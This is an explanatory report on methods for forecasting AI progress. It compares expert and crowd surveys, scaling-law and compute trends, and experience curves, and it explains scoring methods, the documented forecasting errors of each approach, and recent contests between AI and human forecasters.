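# Forecasting AI progress with expert judgment, experience curves and scaling laws, and combining them

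## What is forecast, by whom, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasters estimate how capable artificial intelligence will become, how much it will cost, and when it will reach particular levels of ability. Governments use these forecasts to plan regulation, companies use them to plan chip orders and data centers, and safety researchers use them to decide which problems to work on first. Some forecasters ask experts what they expect, some extend the cost curves of past technologies, and some extrapolate measurements of AI models. These groups mostly trained in different fields and publish in different places.

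### The three traditions

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numerical forecasts based on their judgment, usually probabilities or dates. Survey teams send questionnaires to AI researchers, and research institutes question the same panel repeatedly. Websites such as Metaculus and Manifold collect forecasts from the public, including some superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than the answer a year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. Forecasters can take account of things that haven't been measured, such as a rumored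 breakthrough or a coming law, but nobody can rerun their reasoning on other data.

Economists, engineers and energy analysts collect prices, production volumes and performance figures for a technology, such as solar panels or transistors, and fit a simple rule to them. An experience curve, or Wright's law, relates unit cost to cumulative production. A Moore-type trend assumes that cost or performance changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. Forecasters use the fitted rule to predict future cost or performance, often with a range based on the size of the same rule's past errors. Most of this work concerns technologies other than AI. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, pointed out that extrapolation had proved effective for technology in general but that there was not yet evidence that it was effective for AI.

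AI laboratories and research groups such as Epoch AI and METR measure the models directly. They record the compute (total amount of calculation) used in each training run, the model's error when it predicts text, and its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. Other forecasts of this kind extend the trend in a capability measure over time, a practice much older than today's language models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The extended line showed a program overtaking Garry Kasparov in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him.

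### From spending to "human-level" AI

These groups seldom forecast the same quantity, but their targets form a chain. Spending on chips and the chips' price-performance determine how much computation is available. More training compute lowers the model's error, which tends to bring higher benchmark scores and the ability to finish longer tasks. Those abilities affect productivity and jobs. The chain ends with dates for "human-level" AI.

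The early links are related by multiplication, so a forecaster can derive growth in training compute from growth in training cost and in chip performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds for the training compute of frontier language models. The close match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020.

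No similar calculation converts model error into useful ability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2020 that error falls smoothly as compute grows, while scores on particular tasks often jump, and that researchers did not understand well what a given error meant for future tasks. METR's time horizon is one attempt at a more meaningful measure of ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note that more recent data suggest a faster pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

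Forecast dates for human-level AI depend heavily on the definition. The survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years between two definitions that sound nearly alike.

| Quantity | Recent figure | Who mainly forecasts it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | Epoch AI: 3.5× a year | AI trend analysts, sometimes with expert judgment about budgets |
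| Hardware price-performance | Epoch AI: 1.49× a year | Users of experience curves and Moore-type trends |
| Training compute | Epoch AI: 5× a year | AI trend analysts |
| Model error | Falls smoothly as compute grows | Users of scaling laws |
| Benchmark scores | Epoch AI: 14 points a year on its own capability index | AI trend analysts, experts and crowds |
| Time horizon | Sarma and colleagues: doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | AI trend analysts, experts and crowds |
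| Economic effects | Sarma and colleagues: not yet visible in aggregate statistics in early 2026 | Economists and expert panels |
| Date of "human-level" AI | Sarma and colleagues: 2047 (2023 survey), about 2033 (Metaculus, early 2026, with an easier definition) | Experts and crowds, and builders of compute-based models |

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and economic forecasts and specific arrival dates as low. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it has been.

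### Log scales, S-curves and ranges

Most of the early links grow by multiplication, so forecasters measure them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. If compute grows fivefold a year, from 1 to 5, 25 and then 125, the yearly increase rises from 4 to 100 even though the growth rate is constant. The base-10 logarithms of these values are 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, which form a straight line that is easy to extrapolate. One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Fivefold annual growth is therefore 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling time of 5.2 months. Logarithms also turn the multiplication between links into addition, so 0.54 OOM a year from spending and 0.17 from cheaper computation add up to about 0.7.

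Benchmark scores need different treatment because they cannot pass 100%. A typical test has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As models improve steadily, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens near the top, tracing an S-shaped curve. Analysts can straighten the curve by converting scores to odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. A model that scores 2% gets one answer right for every 49 wrong, and at 4% it gets one right for every 24, so its odds have roughly doubled. Going from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. On this measure, the two-point gain is almost as large as the ten-point gain.

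The choice greatly affects a forecast. Suppose a model's score starts at 2% and the corresponding odds double every six months. The score reaches 7.5% after one year, 25% after two, 57% after three and 84% after four. Extending a straight line through the first year's scores would give 24% after four years.

A forecast also needs a statement of uncertainty. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance that the outcome is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. For example, someone who forecasts a median time horizon of 3 hours, with an 80% range of 2 to 5 hours, thinks there is a 10% chance that it will be less than 2 hours and a 10% chance that it will be more than 5.

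Some published ranges describe uncertainty about average past growth rather than future growth. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that hardware price-performance has grown 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 7.3-fold gain, with a range of 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold. Future growth could depart from the past average (price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled), so a forecast range should be wider.

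### Scoring one forecast several ways

In a made-up example based on the 3-hour forecast, the best model's time horizon was 15 minutes last year and is 1 hour now. The forecaster gives a median of 3 hours for a year from now, a range of 2 to 5 hours, and a 25% probability that the horizon will exceed 4 hours. A year later, the horizon is 6 hours.

The error in log units is log₁₀(6/3), or 0.30 OOM, which is one doubling. An outcome of 1.5 hours would have produced an error of the same size in the other direction. Measured in hours, the two errors differ (3 hours and 1.5 hours), and the largest quantities would dominate an average.

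The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here the forecast was 25% and the event happened, so the score is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 25% expects a score of 0.19 from saying so and 0.25 from saying 0%.

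Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Six hours is outside the range of 2 to 5 hours, so this forecast missed, but a good forecaster's 80% ranges should miss one time in five, so coverage has to be judged over many forecasts. About sixteen of twenty such ranges should contain the outcome, and a good forecaster would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting ten or fewer. That calculation assumes the questions are independent. AI questions often aren't, because one year of surprisingly fast progress across the field can push all twenty outcomes out of their ranges. A range from one minute to one century would never miss, so a score must also take the width of the ranges into account.

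None of these numbers measures whether the forecaster did better than a simple rule, so analysts also compare the forecast with a naive baseline, which requires no insight. The baseline "no change" gives 1 hour and misses by 0.78 OOM, much more than the forecaster did. The baseline "same growth as last year" gives another quadrupling, to 4 hours, and misses by 0.18 OOM, less than the forecaster, who expected a slowdown. Many quantities in AI have grown steadily for years, so the second baseline is harder to beat, and beating only "no change" is weak evidence of skill.

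In a hindcast, forecasters apply the same comparison to the past, making forecasts from earlier dates with only the data available then and checking them against what happened. Suppose the year-end horizons before the forecast were 2, 5, 15 and 60 minutes. The same-growth rule predicts 12.5 minutes from the first two figures, when the actual horizon was 15, and 45 minutes from the second and third, when it was 60. These errors are 0.08 and 0.12 OOM, and the latest forecast missed by 0.18 OOM. All three predictions were too low because growth was speeding up. The hindcast therefore shows bias as well as the typical size of the error.

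One weakness of hindcasts is that the analyst who picks the rule usually knows the outcome and can discard rules that would have failed. People can hardly hindcast at all, since they cannot forget what happened. An analyst can therefore score hundreds of forecasts from a trend rule on old data in an afternoon, while an expert panel has to wait for the events it forecast. This is one reason the error records of the traditions are so hard to compare.

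### How far apart the traditions remain

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed experts using the Delphi technique, in which participants answer questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part, and 12 of those rated a list of research questions and methods from 1 to 5. They rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62. They also rated how effective long-term forecasting can be as important, at 4.10, but it received the lowest feasibility rating, at 2.13.

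Hybrids of statistical and judgmental forecasting received the highest importance rating of any method, at 4.52. Extrapolation alone scored 4.07, prediction markets 3.18 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. Only five or six people rated the hybrids, so the ranking is weak evidence about which method works best. It does show that some specialists wanted to combine the two approaches early on, when, according to the same paper, little work on hybrids existed.

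Six years later, the RAND review still shows this separation. Sarma and colleagues discuss surveys, crowd forecasts and markets, compute-based models, and trend extrapolation one after another, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. They mention the literature on technology costs only in the introduction, as something that would become more relevant if AI progress stalled. Exceptions to the separation include GATE, an Epoch AI model that joins capability forecasts to a model of the economy. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge relative to superforecasters' forecasting skill. They advise decision-makers to look at the theories of progress behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as independent data points.

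It also treats the shift of several methods toward earlier dates as a stronger signal because it considers the methods independent, which is doubtful. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlate. Survey respondents can read the same compute charts that the modelers use, and the modelers fill gaps in their data with judgment. When two methods draw on the same evidence, their agreement is a weaker signal than it appears.

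## Expert and crowd judgment: how it is gathered and how accurate it has been on AI

Researchers collect forecasts about AI mainly through one-off surveys, tournaments, open websites and standing panels. All four combine numerical estimates from many people. The choice of people, the wording of the question and the method of combining the estimates can each shift the result by years, sometimes by decades.

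### Who answers, and how many answers become one

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% took part. To keep people with strong opinions about AI from dominating the sample, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents and sent many reminders. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample.

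For the main questions, respondents give three points on a probability curve. Some give the years by which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and others give the chance that it happens within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The team then fits a smooth curve through each person's points, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. Taking the median answer can give a different result. In the 2016 round, the averaged curve for the full automation of labor reached 50% after 122 years, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, reports a median answer of 100 years.

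The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some superforecasters and the others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams. In the teams, they explained their reasons in writing, argued, and could change their forecasts. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, and used the median of the participants' answers as the group's forecast.

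Anyone who registers can forecast on Metaculus. Each question has written rules for deciding the outcome. Users can revise their forecasts while the question is open, and the site scores them afterwards. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus shows the median of users' probabilities, weighted towards recent forecasts. It has also calculated a "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to users with better records.

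The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask the same people new questions every month for three years. At launch, the institute listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions for comparison. The panelists forecast quantities such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 and 2040 and explain their forecasts. Their explanations totaled 1.7 million words in the first three rounds. The institute usually reports the median panelist's forecast as the headline figure, but it averages the probabilities for some scenarios.

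Surveying the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds, but one-off surveys mostly compare different people at different times. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* describes an early exception, a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. The survey team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, which they believed nobody had done before for AI forecasts.

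LEAP's expert groups gave surprisingly similar forecasts. When the institute compared pairs of groups question by question, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more skeptical than people who work at AI companies. Superforecasters' answers were indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of forecasts, but when they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases.

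### How wording changes the answer

In 2016, AI Impacts asked some researchers when there would be a 50% chance that AI could perform a certain image-recognition task. Their median answer was 2020. It asked others for the probability that AI could do it by 2026, and their median answer was 50%. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that these answers put the same 50% chance six years apart. People seem to give more cautious forecasts when asked for the probability by a given date than when asked for the date at a given probability.

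The largest difference is between the 2023 survey's forecasts for two definitions of human-level AI. The forecast was 2047 for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines being able to do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
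| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that did every task better should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 to 104 years later. This may be partly because the occupation question follows questions about particular jobs, which could lead people to think of the hardest ones. Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never considered the matter and formed an opinion on the spot, so small changes of wording had large effects. The occupation date also moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next twelve months. AI Impacts knows about the wording problem, so it gives each version of the question to a different random group and publishes all the results.

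One LEAP question led to a dispute over what its answers measured. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of the rapid scenario.

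The pseudonymous blogger titotal, building on a point first raised by a reader called Yarrow Bouchard, explained why the two answers should differ. Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. The institute scores this question by squared error, so the panelist's best answer is that average. Under a score based on absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%. If the panelist had answered 23% with the same expectations about the panel, the implied chance of rapid progress would be only about 5%.

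Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster later wrote that he had misread it. Nobody can tell which question each panelist answered, so the 23% is hard to interpret either as a belief about AI or as a prediction about the panel.

The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that no one can score the forecasts without an agreed outcome. Ezra Karger of the institute added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the criticism had no large effect on the results. titotal accepted both points but recommended asking for the probability of rapid progress directly, then adding questions that can be scored. The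 scenario question was only one of 18, but it was among the few about AI progress in general, and the institute had cited it twice when it introduced the results.

The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose. Presenting that scenario as the low end may also have raised people's expectations.

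### The record of the AI researcher surveys

The 2016 respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. When Alexander graded these predictions in 2023, he judged six too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right.

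The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones had arrived before their median dates and none after. All the median dates were 2024 or later, so in 2023 Alexander could only have found milestones that came early, which makes this imbalance weaker evidence than it seems. The stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Some of the eight had happened before the survey. An AI system beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five others three months after the survey closed, while the median predictions had been four to ten years.

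Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which the milestones would be reached. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many people choose a time span that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years", and would give the same answer whenever they were asked. The two surveys were six years apart, so the predicted dates would have moved by six years if respondents had repeated the same time spans, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The median milestone moved by three years. On this view, the 2016 group looked accurate partly because the milestones happened to arrive after the time span they habitually gave.

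Forecasts for mathematics moved earlier, but not by enough. The median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers for its 2024 round, which it summarizes in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Their median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The example in the question was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

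In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution by its AI to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey's median forecast was exactly 30 years after the survey, but the event came less than two years after people answered, so the median was about 28 years too late. Forecasts of advanced AI have so often been 30 years away that forecasters call the pattern Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt.

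Other experts' forecasts were also far off. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

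AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers to its survey as rough estimates that can justify closer study. It argues that the survey is still worth running because governments have to base decisions on some view of the future, and many informed guesses are often better than one unstated guess.

### The Persuasion Tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those answers with the 2022 forecasts. Three questions asked what scores language models would reach on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July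 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give very poor Brier scores, about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. The four outcomes were not independent, since better reasoning in language models raises all four results. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. Both groups' probabilities were too low on every question, which still suggests a common error.

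The domain experts were clearly closer on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters did better on other topics, such as climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. That year, 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide were captured from the air, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

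The same people, using the same procedure in the same months, underestimated AI progress and overestimated carbon capture, so a general bias toward caution or hype can't explain both errors. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress despite their general forecasting skill. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", and no evidence that it beat "the current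 trend continues".

The tournament was originally meant to find out whether good short-term forecasters hold particular views about long-term dangers. So far, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of existential risk have all been close to zero, so the results give little reason to prefer either side's view of the distant future.

### Metaculus, 2019 to 2023

Errors were less one-sided in an older set of forecasts. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a tournament with prize money and 111 questions on AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias toward faster or slower progress.

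The errors balanced out because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' market values, were slightly high, but chance could explain the difference. When forecasters overestimated, they often missed by a lot, and the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between it and their median.

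These results show that people have not underestimated everything about AI. They are weaker evidence that people can overestimate AI capabilities, because some of the questions measured something other than capabilities. Prieto points out that the computing questions included the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions measured ability most directly, and the error on those was in the same direction as in the Persuasion Tournament.

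Accuracy was modest too. About 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the possible range. On a logarithmic scale where that even spread scores zero, the AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. The AI questions may have been harder. More forecasters did not improve accuracy, at least between 25 and 100 people per question. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

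Alexander cites an analysis that found a similar difference on 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus users beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25 points).

### What people can forecast that a curve cannot

Extrapolation needs a series of past measurements, which many important questions lack. No AI had won Olympiad gold before 2025, so anyone who forecast the date had to reason from related evidence. There is also no trend line for how AI compares in importance with past inventions, but LEAP's experts have estimated it. On average, they gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity or the automobile.

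People can also use news before it appears in any data. In April 2022 Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model that was much like earlier ones but larger, and the Metaculus date for general AI moved sharply earlier. Several users explained that the paper had confirmed that scaling laws still held. But such reactions can be erratic. The date for the easier of the site's two main questions on general AI began at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then fell below its earlier low. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that this happens partly because striking events prompt people to reconsider old arguments, so forecasts can move more than the news justifies.

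Forecasters also need judgment to interpret definitions of general AI, which differ between the two Metaculus questions. The easier question requires a system that can pass the SAT and play video games, and the harder question requires one that can give expert answers in any subject and assemble a Lego set. Forecasters can ask whether a system that meets one definition would also be useful in an office or a factory. They expected one to five years between AI passing these tests and beating humans at everything.

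The adoption of a technology depends on laws, prices, habits and public trust, so its early history may be a poor guide to its later growth. Driverless cars made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and extrapolating from such a short series of small numbers could give almost any result. The median LEAP expert forecast that this share would reach 20% by the end of 2030, while the public forecast 12% and superforecasters 8%. Readers can see from their written reasons which assumptions about regulation or cost explain the differences.

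The first adoption forecasts to come due were closer than those on mathematics, although again mostly low. According to Todd, most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median for revenue at the leading AI companies, $225 billion, may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. (LEAP's benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low.)

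### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with human forecasters. They typically search for news, ask one or more language models for a probability and combine the answers. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead on ForecastBench over the best model at the time, GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this test.

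In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that superforecasters had probably lost their lead. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41, which means that equally good forecasters would often differ by at least this much). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. Some of the test's questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had caught up on these by May. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often require judgment about a single event. In July Cassi AI's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these market and forecasting-site questions.

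The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, which it acknowledges is a weakness of the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises two more objections. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both objections can be checked. First, some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from data. Second, the AI systems may largely be copying the market prices they receive with the questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

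*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the second objection on the results up to August 11. Among the forecasters with enough completed market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they were given, and none reliably did better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, then, parity means the best humans and the best AI system are both about as good as the market.

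Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems forecast at the same time. In the spring 2026 round of its FutureEval tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions given to the AI systems, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no system could copy them. It then merged the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best AI systems. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, compared with 20 points a year earlier.

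*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points between the professional and AI teams in the summer round. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives no evidence that either team was better, although it doesn't prove they were equal. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Adding weaker systems to the AI team made it worse, and a team of all 274 systems finished 12 points behind.

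Neither test shows whether AI systems can forecast AI progress. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but Metaculus's spring analysis broke the scores down by question format, not subject. ForecastBench's published comparisons separate data questions from market questions. No one seems to have published a score for AI systems on AI-progress questions alone, and the evidence from individual forecasts is discouraging. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution within months.

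One possible reason is that Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most of the tournament's questions, but it would push forecasts of a fast-moving field in the same direction as the errors that people have made.

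## Experience curves and Moore-type trends: the models and their measured errors

The largest tests of extrapolation rules on historical data cover chemicals, electronics, energy equipment and household goods. They mainly compare Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, with Moore-type trends, in which cost depends only on time.

### The two rules

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, observed that the cost of an airplane fell as a factory built more of them. His rule is

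cost = a × Zᵇ

where Z is cumulative output (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b is negative if costs are falling. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the learning rate is 1 − 2ᵇ. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b at −0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, the learning rate is 23%. If a panel costs $1.00 when the world has made 100 units of capacity, it should cost 77 cents at 200 units, 59 cents at 400 and 45 cents at 800. The first saving of 23 cents takes 100 more units, and the next, of 18 cents, takes 200.

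The Moore-type trend is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the idea to costs in general and wrote it as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures how erratic the technology's costs are. To estimate μ, a forecaster subtracts the first log cost from the last and divides by the number of years between them. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond found a μ of −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and a K of 0.15. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the forecast for 2023 was 0.82 × e^(−1.0), or $0.30. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*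 (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which is about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was about 0.1 OOM too high.

Many analysts instead fit a straight line to all the past log costs. They treat shocks as temporary and expect cost to return to the line. In a random walk, shocks are permanent and the forecast starts from the latest cost. The difference matters most in the first few years of a forecast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted a line to solar costs up to 2009. Material shortages had recently raised prices, so their forecast for the next year was far below the latest price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

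### Sahal's result

Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that the two rules are equivalent when production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative output grows at a constant rate r and that cost follows a steady Moore-type trend:

Z = Z₀ × e^(rt) and cost = c₀ × e^(μt)

The first equation gives the time needed to reach any level of output, t = ln(Z/Z₀) / r. Putting this into the second equation gives

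cost = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(μ/r)

This is Wright's law with b = μ/r. A product whose cost falls and whose output grows at steady rates will therefore fit an experience curve perfectly, even if making more of it does not lower the cost.

Solar panels come close to this case. Using a longer record than Farmer and Lafond did, Lafond and colleagues estimated μ at −0.121 and r at 0.318. The ratio μ/r is −0.38, the same as the direct estimate of b from cost and output. If output keeps growing at the same rate, the yearly change in log cost is −0.1209 under Wright's law and −0.1213 under the Moore-type trend.

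Annual production is often erratic, but cumulative production is smoother because it is a sum over many years. The yearly growth of magnesium output, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.63 in log units, compared with 0.21 for cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied. The measured values of b were close to μ/r, as Sahal's result requires.

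The result also explains some strange learning rates. Lafond and colleagues estimated a b of −2.59 for US milk, which implies a learning rate of 83%. Milk production was improving by 2% a year, while cumulative output was growing by 0.7% a year and would take about a century to double. The learning rate is so high because it depends on the rate of improvement divided by the even smaller growth rate of cumulative output.

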